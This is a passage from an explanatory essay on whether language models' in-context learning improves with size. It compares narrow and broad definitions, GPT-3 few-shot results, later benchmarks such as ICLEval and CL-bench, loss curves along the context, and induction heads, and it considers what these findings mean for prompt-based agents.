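# Does In-Context Learning Improve with Model Size, and What Follows for AI Agents?

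## What in-context learning is and what it means for it to scale

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to adapt to a task from information in its input, with no change to the model. For example, if a prompt contains a few labelled customer reviews followed by an unlabelled one, the model will usually label the last one, although nobody trained it for that shop or that set of labels. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) made the term common in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which presented OpenAI's GPT-3, and they suggested that larger models are better at in-context learning. Whether larger models are better, and in what sense, matters to anyone who builds agents with language models, because many agents depend on text in their input for nearly everything specific to their job.

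### How a model comes to label a review

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its predictions depend on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers set during training. In pretraining, a developer runs the network over a very large collection of text and gradually adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, the average error in predicting the next token. Post-training then adjusts the parameters further, using example answers, human rankings of answers or automatic rewards, so that the model follows instructions, reasons in steps and uses tools. Post-training can take far less computation than pretraining. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, reports that pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, a unit of total computation, while the human-feedback stage for its successor InstructGPT took 60.

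After training, a model's parameters normally stay fixed, and a user can change only the input. The input can be no longer than the model's context window, which is measured in tokens. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, or a few pages of text. Current models accept far more.

Suppose a shop wants to sort its reviews into positive and negative. It could fine-tune a model by collecting labelled reviews and training the weights further on them. Brown and colleagues say this usually takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples, and the shop would have to repeat the process for its next task. With zero-shot prompting, the shop would instead give the model only an instruction ("Label this review positive or negative") and the review. It could also put demonstrations between the two, such as "Arrived broken" labelled negative and "My son loves it" labelled positive. A prompt with one demonstration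 is one-shot, and a prompt with a few is few-shot. For GPT-3, "a few" typically meant 10 to 100, as many as would fit in the context window.

A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab separates four kinds of information in those demonstrations: what the inputs look like, which outputs are possible, how inputs and outputs correspond, and the format. A model that can already tell praise from complaint may need the examples only to learn that the answer should be a single lowercase word.

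### A narrow meaning and a broad one

Researchers use "in-context learning" in two senses, and part of the disagreement about how it scales comes from moving between them.

In-context learning, in the narrow sense, is learning a task from demonstrations. *A Survey on In-context Learning* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines it formally. The context *C* consists of an optional instruction and *k* demonstrations, (*x*₁, *y*₁) to (*x*ₖ, *y*ₖ). Given a new input *x*, the model *M* assigns each candidate answer *y* a score *f*(*y*, *C*, *x*) and predicts the answer with the highest score. *M* is the same for every task, so a user switches from labelling reviews to translating them by changing *C*.

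A stricter definition requires evidence that the model used the pairing of inputs with outputs. In *Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities*, Breslow, Han and colleagues (2026) gave models artificial tasks, such as reversing a string of eight bits, and ran each task with correct demonstrations and again with the outputs shuffled among the inputs. They credit a model with few-shot in-context learning only if it does better with the correct pairs than with the shuffled ones, and better than chance. The review labeller might well fail this test and still be just as useful to the shop. If it labels reviews just as accurately when the demonstrations mark "Arrived broken" as positive, it was relying on what it already knew about reviews.

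In the broad sense, in-context learning is any use of earlier text to predict or act better later on. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) argue that every kind of sequence in which context non-trivially lowers the loss on later predictions gives rise to some in-context learning. Their test compares two ideal predictors, one with all the observations *o*₁ to *o*ₜ and the other with only the current observation *o*ₜ and its position *t*. If the first has the lower expected loss, context matters in that task. Few-shot learning is then a small part of in-context learning, which also includes following an instruction, continuing a series of measurements, and working out that "it" means the trophy in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". Lampinen and colleagues also describe an early experiment in which a prompt that announced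 a "masterful French translator" but contained no demonstrations improved translations more than simple few-shot prompts did.

Breslow and colleagues explicitly reject the broad definition and call a mere fall in loss along a sequence a weaker phenomenon. Their objection is reasonable for a study of mechanisms, since a definition broad enough to include pronouns doesn't pick out a single ability. But the broad definition is more useful for agents because of what an agent's context contains.

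### What an agent takes from its context

A prompt-based agent is a language model that acts in repeated steps and whose behaviour comes from text in its context, with no training for the particular task. Around the model sits a harness, the software that assembles the context, runs the tools and stores notes. *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026) describes the arrangement in similar terms: the history of the interaction and the available state go into one textual context, from which the model predicts the next action, either a reply in words or a structured call to a tool. Since the weights do not change between steps, *Memento-Skills* (2026) concludes that all of the agent's adaptation has to come from the input. For an agent that answers the shop's reviews, that input would hold:

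- instructions, such as the goal, the shop's rules on refunds and the tone to take;
- descriptions of tools, for example how to look up an order (a model can take up a new tool from its description alone, according to *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026), though fine-tuning for tool use is effective as well);
- worked examples of good replies;
- the agent's own history in the present task, including the tool calls it has made and what came back;
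- notes from earlier tasks.

The notes can be plain. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) includes the prompt from a working system. The prompt has a block of past experience before the current task. An entry names a similar earlier task, records whether it succeeded or had issues, and lists the lessons from it.

Only the worked examples fully fit the narrow definition. Old episodes are close to demonstrations, but refund rules and tool descriptions are not, and an agent can fail by misreading any of them. Most of the research tests demonstrations, so it covers only part of what an agent builder needs to know.

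### Level, gain and efficiency

"In-context learning improves with size" can mean at least three things. A larger model may perform better when given context. It may have a larger in-context gain, which is its performance with the added context minus its performance without it. Or it may have higher in-context efficiency, meaning it needs fewer examples or observations to reach a given gain.

An invented case shows how far these can diverge. Two models label the shop's reviews, first from an instruction alone and then with examples.

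| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without examples | 40% | 70% |
| Accuracy with examples | 50% | 80% |
| Gain in percentage points | 10 | 10 |
| Share of errors removed | 17% | 33% |
| Examples needed for that gain | 16 | 4 |

The level is 30 points higher in the large model. The gain in points is the same, since each model gets ten more reviews right out of every hundred. Those ten are a sixth of the small model's original 60 errors and a third of the large model's original 30. Efficiency differs by a factor of four. The same table could therefore support the claim that in-context learning does not scale, that it doubles, or that it quadruples, depending on whether the measure is the gain in points, the share of errors removed, or efficiency.

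The right measure depends on the decision. A shop choosing between the two models should compare their levels and prices. If it has already chosen a model and is deciding whether to write examples, it can use the gain in points to estimate how many labels they will correct. Efficiency matters most when examples are scarce or the context window is short. It needs careful interpretation because reaching a given gain is different from reaching a given accuracy; the large model, for example, passes 50% accuracy with no examples.

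Gains may also be unequal, because a model that starts with high accuracy has little room to improve. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) found this in models that take images as well as text. On ordinary pictures, most of the models with 30 billion parameters or more named colours and shapes with over 95% accuracy before seeing a demonstration, so examples could add a few points at most. Gains can also be small when there is room for more. On the study's harder tasks, Qwen3-VL 32B started at 86.9% on ordinary pictures and was still below 100% after sixteen demonstrations.

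The gain can also be negative. In *Using Vision Language Foundation Models to Generate Plant Simulation Configurations* (2026), models estimated properties such as the number and position of plants from an image, and few-shot examples increased their errors in several set-ups. The models copied values from the examples instead of estimating them from the image. Smaller models did this more, but larger ones did it too.

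Zero-shot prompts usually still contain an instruction, and following it is in-context learning in the broad sense. Brown and colleagues note that a zero-shot request can be unfairly hard because the expected format is unclear. For example, a person asked for a table of world records in the 200 metres might not know which columns to include. Demonstrations make the format clear. If a later model can work out the format from the instruction alone, the measured gain from demonstrations shrinks because the model has become better at using its context. A falling gain is therefore weak evidence of a falling ability unless the level of performance is reported with it.

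### Size, training compute and model generation

Model size is the number of parameters. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used in training, and it grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of text. A model's generation is its place in the developer's series of releases. People may call a model "bigger" in any of these three senses, and the three do not always increase together.

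Model size and training compute can vary separately. Google DeepMind's Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters of its Gopher model and trained on more text, with the same compute. With five demonstrations in the prompt, Chinchilla averaged 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, while Gopher averaged 60.0%, as Türkoğlu recounts. These figures come without zero-shot scores, so they don't show which model gained more from the demonstrations. Post-training can also put a smaller model ahead of a larger one. Human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion.

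Newer models are not always larger. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* estimated that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, had around 200 and 400 billion parameters, probably about a tenth as many as the earlier GPT-4. Models also change in how much they can do with each parameter. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, cites an estimate that capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. Li accepts this estimate for skills such as reasoning and following instructions but found no such trend for obscure facts, which a model has to store one by one. An old and a new model of the same size may therefore know about as much but differ widely in what they can do with a prompt.

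Even the parameter count is ambiguous for many recent models, because they are mixtures of experts, in which only some of the parameters process any one token. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that the model has one trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. Li found that the total better predicts how many facts such a model holds, but this does not settle which number matters for learning from context.

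Outsiders usually have neither for the strongest models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training durations for several of their most resource-intensive systems, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) graded thirteen developers, and six of them, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, scored zero for information about the model itself, which includes its size. Researchers can estimate a model's parameter count from how much it has memorised, but only roughly. Li's 90% interval runs from about a third of the estimate to three times it, so a model estimated at one trillion parameters might have 330 billion or three trillion. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*,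 points out that without the count, nobody can tell whether a model's advantage comes from better methods, better data or more parameters.

Even when parameter counts are published, comparing models from different developers is an unreliable way to measure the effect of size. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) tested several open models on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and interpreted its results as confirming that size is among the most important influences. Yet Phi-4, despite its small size, beat Llama 3.2 on every task and in some cases Llama 3.1 and Mistral. Training differences between model families were evidently large enough to hide the effect of size.

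The comparison that isolates size uses one family of models, trained at several sizes on the same data with the same recipe. The classic example is the GPT-3 family, which has eight models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Even this design doesn't hold compute constant, because a larger model needs more arithmetic for each token. It shows the effect of adding parameters at a fixed amount of data. The effect at a fixed compute budget is a separate question, which the comparison of Chinchilla with Gopher addressed. Models that share a brand name may also have been trained on different amounts of text or given different post-training. Models that have only been pretrained make a cleaner test because they avoid differences in post-training.

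Comparing model generations is still useful. A builder who replaces last year's model with this year's can measure whether the agent now needs fewer examples and, if it does, shorten the prompt. But the new model differs in training data, post-training and perhaps size, so the comparison cannot show that size was the reason.

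## Few-shot accuracy in small and large models

Much of the belief that larger models are better at in-context learning comes from the experiments that introduced GPT-3. Brown and colleagues trained eight models on 300 billion tokens each and tested them zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot, usually drawing the demonstrations at random from the task's training data.

Averaged over 42 benchmarks, zero-shot accuracy rose steadily with model size, and few-shot accuracy rose faster. Brown and colleagues inferred from the widening gap that larger models are better at learning from context, though they warned against treating the average as a rigorous benchmark. In the scores they published for each task at each size, the gain from demonstrations grew with size on some tasks, stayed flat on others and sometimes fell.

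### Gains on individual tasks in GPT-3

The strongest support for the inference comes from a task the researchers invented. They put a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of a word, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and the model had to recover the word. The table compares this task with TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, for five of the eight models.

| Parameters | Symbol removal, 1 example | Symbol removal, 100 examples | TriviaQA, no examples | TriviaQA, 64 examples | TriviaQA gain in points |
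|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.0% | 0.1% | 4.2% | 7.0% | 2.8 |
| 1.3 billion | 1.2% | 4.2% | 19.7% | 32.1% | 12.4 |
| 6.7 billion | 3.5% | 11.0% | 38.7% | 51.6% | 12.9 |
| 13 billion | 6.6% | 27.3% | 41.8% | 57.5% | 15.7 |
| 175 billion | 45.4% | 67.2% | 64.3% | 71.2% | 6.9 |

On the symbol-removal task, the largest model did better with one example than the 13-billion-parameter model did with a hundred. With no examples, the largest model scored only 8.3%, so most of its success depended on the examples. Larger models gained more accuracy as examples were added, so they used examples more efficiently as well as scoring higher. A plain-language description of the task also improved accuracy.

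Larger models did not succeed at every artificial task. None of the eight models scored above 0.44% at reversing the letters of a word, even with a hundred examples. The models process text in tokens that average about 0.7 of a word, which makes tasks about single letters difficult for them.

On TriviaQA, by contrast, GPT-3 gained less than half as much from examples as the 13-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy rose from 64.3% with no examples to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with 64. GPT-3 had less room to improve, but that doesn't explain the whole difference, because the examples removed 19% of its errors and 27% of the smaller model's. Examples on a trivia test mostly show what kind of answer to give, since they don't contain the fact needed for the next question, and the largest model may have needed less help with the kind of answer. On WebQuestions, which also tests factual knowledge,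 GPT-3 rose from 14.4% to 41.5%, a slightly larger gain than the 13-billion-parameter model's. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions, or the style of their answers, were unlike the text GPT-3 had trained on, in which case the examples had more to convey.

On CoQA, which asks questions about a passage in the form of a conversation, GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with a few. These scores measure the overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer. The gains were small because GPT-3 was already near the human score, but they were larger in the bigger models. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the best ending to a story or set of instructions, demonstrations changed accuracy by half a point or less at every size, while zero-shot accuracy rose from 33.7% in the smallest model to 78.9% in the largest. Few-shot accuracy therefore also rose by about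 45 points, which could be mistaken for an improvement in in-context learning.

Results on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, show a third pattern. Brown and colleagues presented it as a fill-in-the-blank exercise, so that examples could make clear that the answer was a single word. Below 2.7 billion parameters, the effect of the examples was erratic: the smallest model lost 21 points, the 760-million-parameter model gained two or three, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model lost almost seven. Every model from 2.7 billion parameters upwards gained between 9 and 11 points. The gain was 11 points at 2.7 billion and 10 at 175 billion, so a 65-fold increase in size did not increase it.

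### Whether the examples teach anything

Even a large gain in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that a model has learned a task from its examples. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020) made this point in *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, immediately after the GPT-3 paper came out. The post's main evidence was GPT-3's average accuracy on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. Accuracy jumps with the first example in each task and then, as nostalgebraist read the graph, stays close to flat. A model that was learning from the examples should have kept improving as it saw more of them.

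The published averages mostly support this. GPT-3 scored 58.2% with no examples, 68.9% with one and 73.2% with 32, so the first example added 10.7 points and the next 31 added 4.3. The later examples helped GPT-3 a few points more than they helped smaller models. They added 2.6 points to the 13-billion-parameter model's score and lowered the smallest model's by 4.2.

Some of the gain also comes from a task on which GPT-3 did no better than guessing, even with examples. In WiC, one of the eight tasks, the model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored 0% with no examples and 49.4% with 32, while guessing would have scored 50%. It apparently learned how to give a usable answer but nothing about the task itself, yet this added about six points to the eight-task average.

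In a sharper argument, nostalgebraist considered the arithmetic tests, in which Brown and colleagues put 50 correct sums in the prompt before each question. If the model learned to add during training, the examples can only indicate that the task is addition, and one or two should be enough. If the model instead works out the meaning of "plus" from the examples, that would be a remarkable general reasoning ability, which Brown and colleagues do not claim. In either case, it is hard to see why a fiftieth example would help after the first 49.

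The scores on two-digit addition fit this argument very well. GPT-3 got 76.9% right with no examples, 99.6% with one and 100% with fifty. The 13-billion-parameter model rose from 15.4% with no examples to 73.0% with one, then fell to 55.5% with fifty. The scores on harder sums fit less well. Between one example and fifty, GPT-3 improved from 65.5% to about 80% on three-digit addition and from 14.0% to 25.5% on four-digit addition. The later examples helped on these sums, but they did not necessarily teach GPT-3 to carry digits. A long run of correct sums may simply make another correct sum a more likely continuation. Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation, since Brown and colleagues found only 17 of their 2,000 three-digit additions in the training data.

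Another objection is that extra parameters had stopped helping much on some tasks. On QuAC, a dialogue-based reading test, few-shot performance rose only from 40.9 to 44.3 between the two largest models, while the best fine-tuned model scored 74.4. But other tasks stayed flat through the smaller sizes and then improved. ANLI tests whether a model can judge if one sentence follows from another. In its third and hardest round, where chance is about 33%, every GPT-3 model up to 13 billion parameters scored close to chance in the few-shot test, and the largest, with 175 billion, scored 40.2%. The estimated standard deviation was 1.2 points, so noise is unlikely to explain the gain. Tasks that levelled off at 175 billion parameters could also have done so only temporarily.

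Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) later named jumps like this in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. But a jump in few-shot accuracy may have little to do with in-context learning. On two-digit addition, accuracy rose from 15.4% to 76.9% between the two largest models without any examples. Symbol removal is a better candidate for a jump that reflects in-context learning, because even the largest model could rarely do it without examples.

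In a later review of the post, nostalgebraist stood by most of the criticism but admitted to having assumed that no one would use few-shot prompting in practice. People did, and it mattered little to them whether the examples taught the model a task or only identified it. The difference does matter for predicting how a model will handle an unfamiliar task. Accuracy on familiar benchmarks cannot show which the examples are doing, and experiments with deliberately wrong labels are a better test.

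### The same benchmarks with later models

Later developers raised scores on many of these benchmarks without making models larger. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Small Language Models*, tested models with 100 million to 5 billion parameters, normally with five examples in the prompt. The best of Microsoft's Phi models, which have at most 3.8 billion parameters, averaged 72.4% across MMLU and two sets of school science questions, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge. GPT-3, at least 46 times as large, had scored 70.1% on ARC Easy and 51.5% on ARC Challenge. Lu and colleagues attribute much of Phi's lead to carefully prepared training data, but also suspect some overfitting to particular tests.

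The survey compared these small models with and without examples on eight tasks. Five examples raised accuracy by 2.1 points on average. Google's Gemma 2 gained the most, 4.8 points, while LaMini lost more than two. Larger models tended to gain more. This agrees with the GPT-3 average, but the models came from different developers, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size.

HellaSwag again showed almost no gain from examples, as did PIQA, a test of everyday physical sense on which GPT-3 had also barely benefited. On ARC Challenge, nearly all the small models gained clearly from examples, whereas GPT-3 had gone from 51.4% to 51.5%. Whether examples help on a benchmark evidently depends on the model and its training as well as on the questions.

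Stronger models may gain nothing from examples. *CL4SE* (2026) includes a software-engineering test of five models with zero to five examples. Claude 3.5 scored lowest without examples, at 50.2%, and rose to 64.8% with one. GPT-oss-120B rose from 61.0% to 69.3% with one example and 72.8% with five. DeepSeek-V3 started at 73.9%, gained four points from the first example, and lost most of that gain by the fifth. Qwen3-Max scored highest without examples, at 78.5%, and did worse with any number of them, although it could still have gained more than 20 points. These results go against a simple rule that better models gain more from demonstrations. Four of the five models got most of their gain from the first one or two examples.

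### Copying and rule learning

Benchmarks like these test the use of context together with knowledge and language skill. In *ICLEval*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2024) tried to isolate the use of context. They built 12 tasks, with 2,040 test items in total, in which prior knowledge helps little. Some of the tasks test copying, and the others test rule learning.

In one copying task, a random string such as "521351caba13f591" appears in a passage, and the model has to complete it when the first half appears again. In the other, the model has to find the text for a given key in a list containing many similar keys. The rule-learning tasks give worked examples of a transformation. The model might have to reorder four words, remove duplicates, or work out which elements of a list of numbers to keep. A model can do almost none of this without the context, so its score is close to its in-context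 gain.

The scores for Meta's Llama models allow comparisons of size within a generation, and of generations at similar sizes:

| Model | Copying by key | Order rules | Counting, duplicates and relations | Number-list rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 33% | 54% | 27% | 42% |
| Llama 65B | 49% | 85% | 47% | 58% |
| Llama 2 7B | 45% | 63% | 32% | 45% |
| Llama 2 70B | 43% | 87% | 59% | 58% |
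| Llama 3 8B | 87% | 94% | 61% | 63% |
| Llama 3 70B | 91% | 94% | 87% | 66% |

Larger models were usually better at learning rules, but copying accuracy was hardly related to size. Llama 2 was slightly worse at copying with 70 billion parameters than with 7 billion, while Llama 3 scored roughly twice as high as Llama 2 at both sizes. On random strings in ordinary prose, TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, matched Llama 65B at 89%. The two Llama 3 models scored only 57% and 64% there, which Chen and colleagues attribute mainly to how the models' tokenizer splits such strings.

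The table also shows that rule learning does not depend on model size alone. Llama 3 8B beat Llama 65B in every column with an eighth of the parameters, so the differences in their training mattered at least as much as the extra size. More text of the same kind might not have had that effect. In another model, Baichuan2-7B, the average score on these tasks almost stopped rising after about 220 billion of its 2.6 trillion pretraining tokens, while its factual knowledge kept growing.

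Model size can still matter when a lookup takes several steps. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test in which three Qwen3 models had to track variables through six steps. With 2,000 tokens of input, all three models answered 30 out of 30 questions correctly. The model with 8 billion parameters got only 9 right at 16,000 tokens and 10 at 28,000, while the models with 14 and 32 billion still got all 30. The test covered only one model family and one task, and it was too easy to separate the two larger models. Still, it suggests that a small model's good score on a single lookup is not good evidence that it can chain several together.

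Copying may also explain an odd result about the choice of examples. In *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models*, Margatina, Schick and colleagues (2023) tested 15 GPT and OPT models, ranging from about 125 million to 30 billion parameters, on 24 tasks, with 16 examples per task. They chose the examples at random, for variety, for being hard for the model to predict, or for similarity in meaning to the test question. Similar examples worked best. With them, GPT-2 (124 million parameters) had higher average accuracy on classification tasks than GPT-NeoX (20 billion) had with random examples.

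A 160-fold difference in model size thus mattered less than the choice of the 16 examples in the prompt. One plausible reason is that the label of a very similar example is often also right for the new input, so a model can do well by copying it. Consistent with this, accuracy fell sharply on almost every dataset when the researchers gave the similar examples random labels.

Margatina and colleagues found that accuracy generally rose with model size, especially on multiple-choice questions. When they report no specific pattern as size increases, they are referring to the ranking of the four ways of choosing examples, which stayed much the same. A possible exception is that the smallest models did better with examples they could predict well, whereas the largest GPT model began to benefit from ones it predicted poorly.

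### Learning new material from a long context

Sorting, copying and list rules are very different from what an agent has to do with an unfamiliar product manual. A small test in the GPT-3 paper comes closer. Brown and colleagues defined invented words, such as "Gigamuru" for a Japanese musical instrument, and GPT-3 used them correctly in sentences. nostalgebraist thought this more remarkable than most of the benchmarks, but complained that the paper reported only six attempts and did not compare model sizes.

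*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the same kind of ability on a much larger scale. Experts wrote 500 contexts containing material unlikely to be in models' training data, such as the legal system of a fictional country, the rules of a new game or records from an experiment. The contexts come with 1,899 tasks. In one task, a model gets the documentation for an invented fleet of delivery drones, and a user asks it to launch an urgent delivery of hazardous goods with a command that does not exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused the command, but it failed the task because its alternative plan left out the required request for airspace clearance, which the documentation described.

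Ten leading models, all with reasoning switched on, solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%, and DeepSeek V3.2 came last with 13.2%. A model tested without the contexts solved under 1%, so here too almost all of the accuracy comes from the contexts.

The low percentages partly reflect strict marking. A task has 16.6 criteria on average, and an answer has to meet all of them. If a model met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. Failures probably cluster in practice, but a score of 23.7% is compatible with answers that are mostly right. For an agent, the strict standard is often appropriate, since a delivery plan without airspace clearance is useless however good the rest is.

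Models did worst on tasks that required them to discover a law or pattern in data. They solved 11.8% of these, about six points below their results on tasks that required them to apply stated rules and procedures. Dou and colleagues found that ignoring relevant context accounted for a smaller share of failures in better models, at 55% for GPT-5.1 and 66% for Doubao 1.6. Misapplying the context was about equally common in the failures of strong and weak models, at 60% to 66%. As general ability increases, models seem to get better at finding the relevant passage sooner than they get better at using it correctly. *CLBench-V* (2026), a benchmark that includes images, makes a similar distinction, with separate levels for finding evidence, applying new information and learning new knowledge.

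These results can't be plotted against model size because the developers of most of these models do not publish parameter counts. Scores also did not rise consistently from one generation to the next. When *From Context to Skills* (2026) repeated the test on three OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 solved 11.1%, GPT-5.1 solved 21.1% and GPT-5.2 solved 18.2%. GPT-5.2 had also trailed GPT-5.1 by 5.6 points in the original run. All of these models date from 2025, so current models may score higher.

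Preparing the context first helps somewhat. *From Context to Skills* had a system turn each context into written guidance, which raised GPT-4.1's score to 16.5% and GPT-5.1's to 25.8%. For GPT-4.1, that closed about half the gap to unaided GPT-5.1. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) found that twelve existing methods offered limited gains over giving the model the full context. Missing information was not the main problem, since 95.5% of the marking criteria examined in that study could be traced to the task or its context.

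*HABIT-Bench* (2026), in which models infer a person's habits from records collected over time, comes closest to a size comparison on learning from scattered evidence. It tested Qwen3 models from 4 billion to 235 billion parameters with several memory systems, and random guessing would score 25%. With one system, accuracy rose from 29.4% in the smallest model to 33.1% in the largest. With another, it was 28.1% at 14 billion parameters, 25.0% at 32 billion and 27.0% at 235 billion. The researchers changed the model that maintains the memory together with the one that answers, and used a revised procedure for the largest model, so these figures do not isolate the effect of size. Still, most of the difficulty remained even with a much larger model. A higher product tier does not guarantee better results either. On Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, which rewards improvement over a sequence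 of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranks above Claude Opus 4.7.

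## Prediction error along the context and the attention heads behind it

Few-shot benchmarks measure in-context learning one task at a time, so the result depends on which tasks researchers choose. Another method needs no tasks. Researchers run a model over ordinary documents and measure how much its loss falls from early to late positions. Later tokens are usually easier to predict because the model has more text to go on, so the fall in loss measures in-context learning in the broad sense, meaning how much the earlier text helps the model predict what follows.

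The two measures seem to give different results on whether in-context learning improves with model size. In the GPT-3 models, the average gain from examples grew with size, but the fall in loss between the 50th and the 500th token is almost the same in tiny models and large ones. Much of the difference arises because subtracting one loss from the other leaves out information, and because the two measures depend on different parts of the network.

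### Loss at each position

The loss on a token, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token before seeing it. A loss of 3 nats corresponds to a probability of about 5%, and lowering the loss by 0.4 nats multiplies the probability by about 1.5.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on web text, in stretches of 1,024 tokens. For a model of a given size, loss fell roughly as a power law in the token's position. Each doubling of the position lowered the loss by about the same percentage, whether from the 10th token to the 20th or from the 500th to the 1,000th.

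Kaplan and colleagues found that loss fell steadily with model size at every token position except the first, where the model has almost nothing to read. In larger models, loss also fell faster over the early tokens. The researchers suggested that larger models are more efficient at detecting patterns from little context, which would be a gain in in-context efficiency.

The length of the training context also affects how well models predict those early tokens. Even modestly sized models trained only on eight-token stretches predicted these tokens better than the largest models did, because they could use all their capacity for short contexts.

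### A score that hardly changes with size

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, reduced the curve to a single score, the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th. They chose the two positions somewhat arbitrarily. By the 50th token a model can usually identify the language and kind of document, and the 500th is near the end of a 512-token passage.

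The later loss was about 0.4 nats lower than the earlier one in nearly every model, from one with two layers to one with 13 billion parameters. Comparing the loss at other positions gave similar results, though for some positions the drop was slightly larger in small models.

Large models still predicted better at every position in the context. They gained almost all of their lead early, most of it within the first ten tokens, and then kept it. Some invented numbers show how this produces a score that is flat across model sizes.

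| | Small model | Large model | Lead of the large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at token 1 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| Loss at token 10 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| Loss at token 50 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Loss at token 500 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Fall from token 50 to token 500 | 0.4 | 0.4 | |
| Fall from token 1 to token 500 | 3.4 | 4.4 | |

The two models benefit equally from context when measured from the 50th token, but the large model benefits more when measured from the first. Since both models start with the same prediction error, the large model's entire lead at the 500th token comes from its use of the text in between. The flat score therefore shows that error falls by about the same amount in small and large models between the 50th and 500th tokens, not that in-context learning is independent of size.

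The early lead also can't be credited entirely to learning from context, because predictions depend on stored knowledge too. To continue "The capital of Peru is", a model needs those words to determine what to predict and stored knowledge to predict "Lima". A loss curve doesn't separate the effects of the two. Olsson and colleagues suggest that large models may need less information from the context because they have more stored knowledge about the world.

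The same fall in loss may also be harder for a large model to achieve. The small model's loss in the table falls from 4.0 to 3.6, which raises the geometric average probability of the right token from about 1.8% to 2.7%. The large model's average rises from about 5% to 7.4%. Both probabilities rise by a factor of 1.5, but the large model was already using the easy clues. Olsson and colleagues make this point and say that it makes the constant score "strange" rather than "shocking".

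A study of much longer contexts seems at first to contradict the flat score. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models*, took Meta's Llama 2 models, which have between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and trained them on another 400 billion tokens in long sequences. They described the loss at a context length of *c* tokens with the formula

*L*(*c*) = (*α*/*c*)^*β* + *γ*

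Here *γ* is the loss that remains however long the context is, and *β* controls how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as the context grows. In the 70-billion-parameter model, each doubling of the context removed about 30% of the loss above *γ*, up to 32,768 tokens. Larger models had a larger *β*, so Xiong and colleagues concluded that they use context more effectively.

The two findings are compatible, because *β* describes a proportional fall and Olsson and colleagues measured an absolute one. In the invented example, a fall of 0.4 is 10% of the small model's loss at the 50th token and 13% of the large model's. A larger model can therefore have a larger exponent but the same drop in nats as a smaller one. The evidence for the larger exponent is also limited. It comes from four models, and the two smaller ones trained on sequences twice as long as the two larger ones did.

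Another weakness of averaging over all tokens is that most tokens in a long document can be predicted from the last few sentences alone. Some researchers now average only over the tokens that distant text helps to predict. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) does this for models with 31 to 821 million parameters, using a separate reference model to pick the tokens. According to the survey *Context Scaling* (2026), this measure predicts scores on long-context benchmarks more reliably than the ordinary average. Experiments on the inside of the network have shown that the choice of tokens matters for shorter contexts too.

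### Induction heads

The models in these studies are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers that represents what it has computed there so far, and each layer adds to it. Feed-forward networks work on one position at a time, while attention heads bring in information from earlier positions. A head gives the current position and every earlier one a weight, with the weights summing to one, and adds the weighted average of information from those positions to the current vector. Only attention heads move information between positions, so any use of context depends on them.

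The best-understood type is the induction head, which continues a repeated pattern. Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dursley", and some sentences later the latest token is "Mrs" again. If each word is a single token, the text has the form A B … A, where A is "Mrs" and B is "Dursley".

1. In an early layer, a different head, called a previous-token head, copies information about A into the vector at B. That vector now records that A came just before.
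2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, the second A, with what the earlier vectors record about their preceding tokens. B matches, so it gets a large weight.
3. The induction head copies information about B to the current position, which raises the probability that the model predicts B next.

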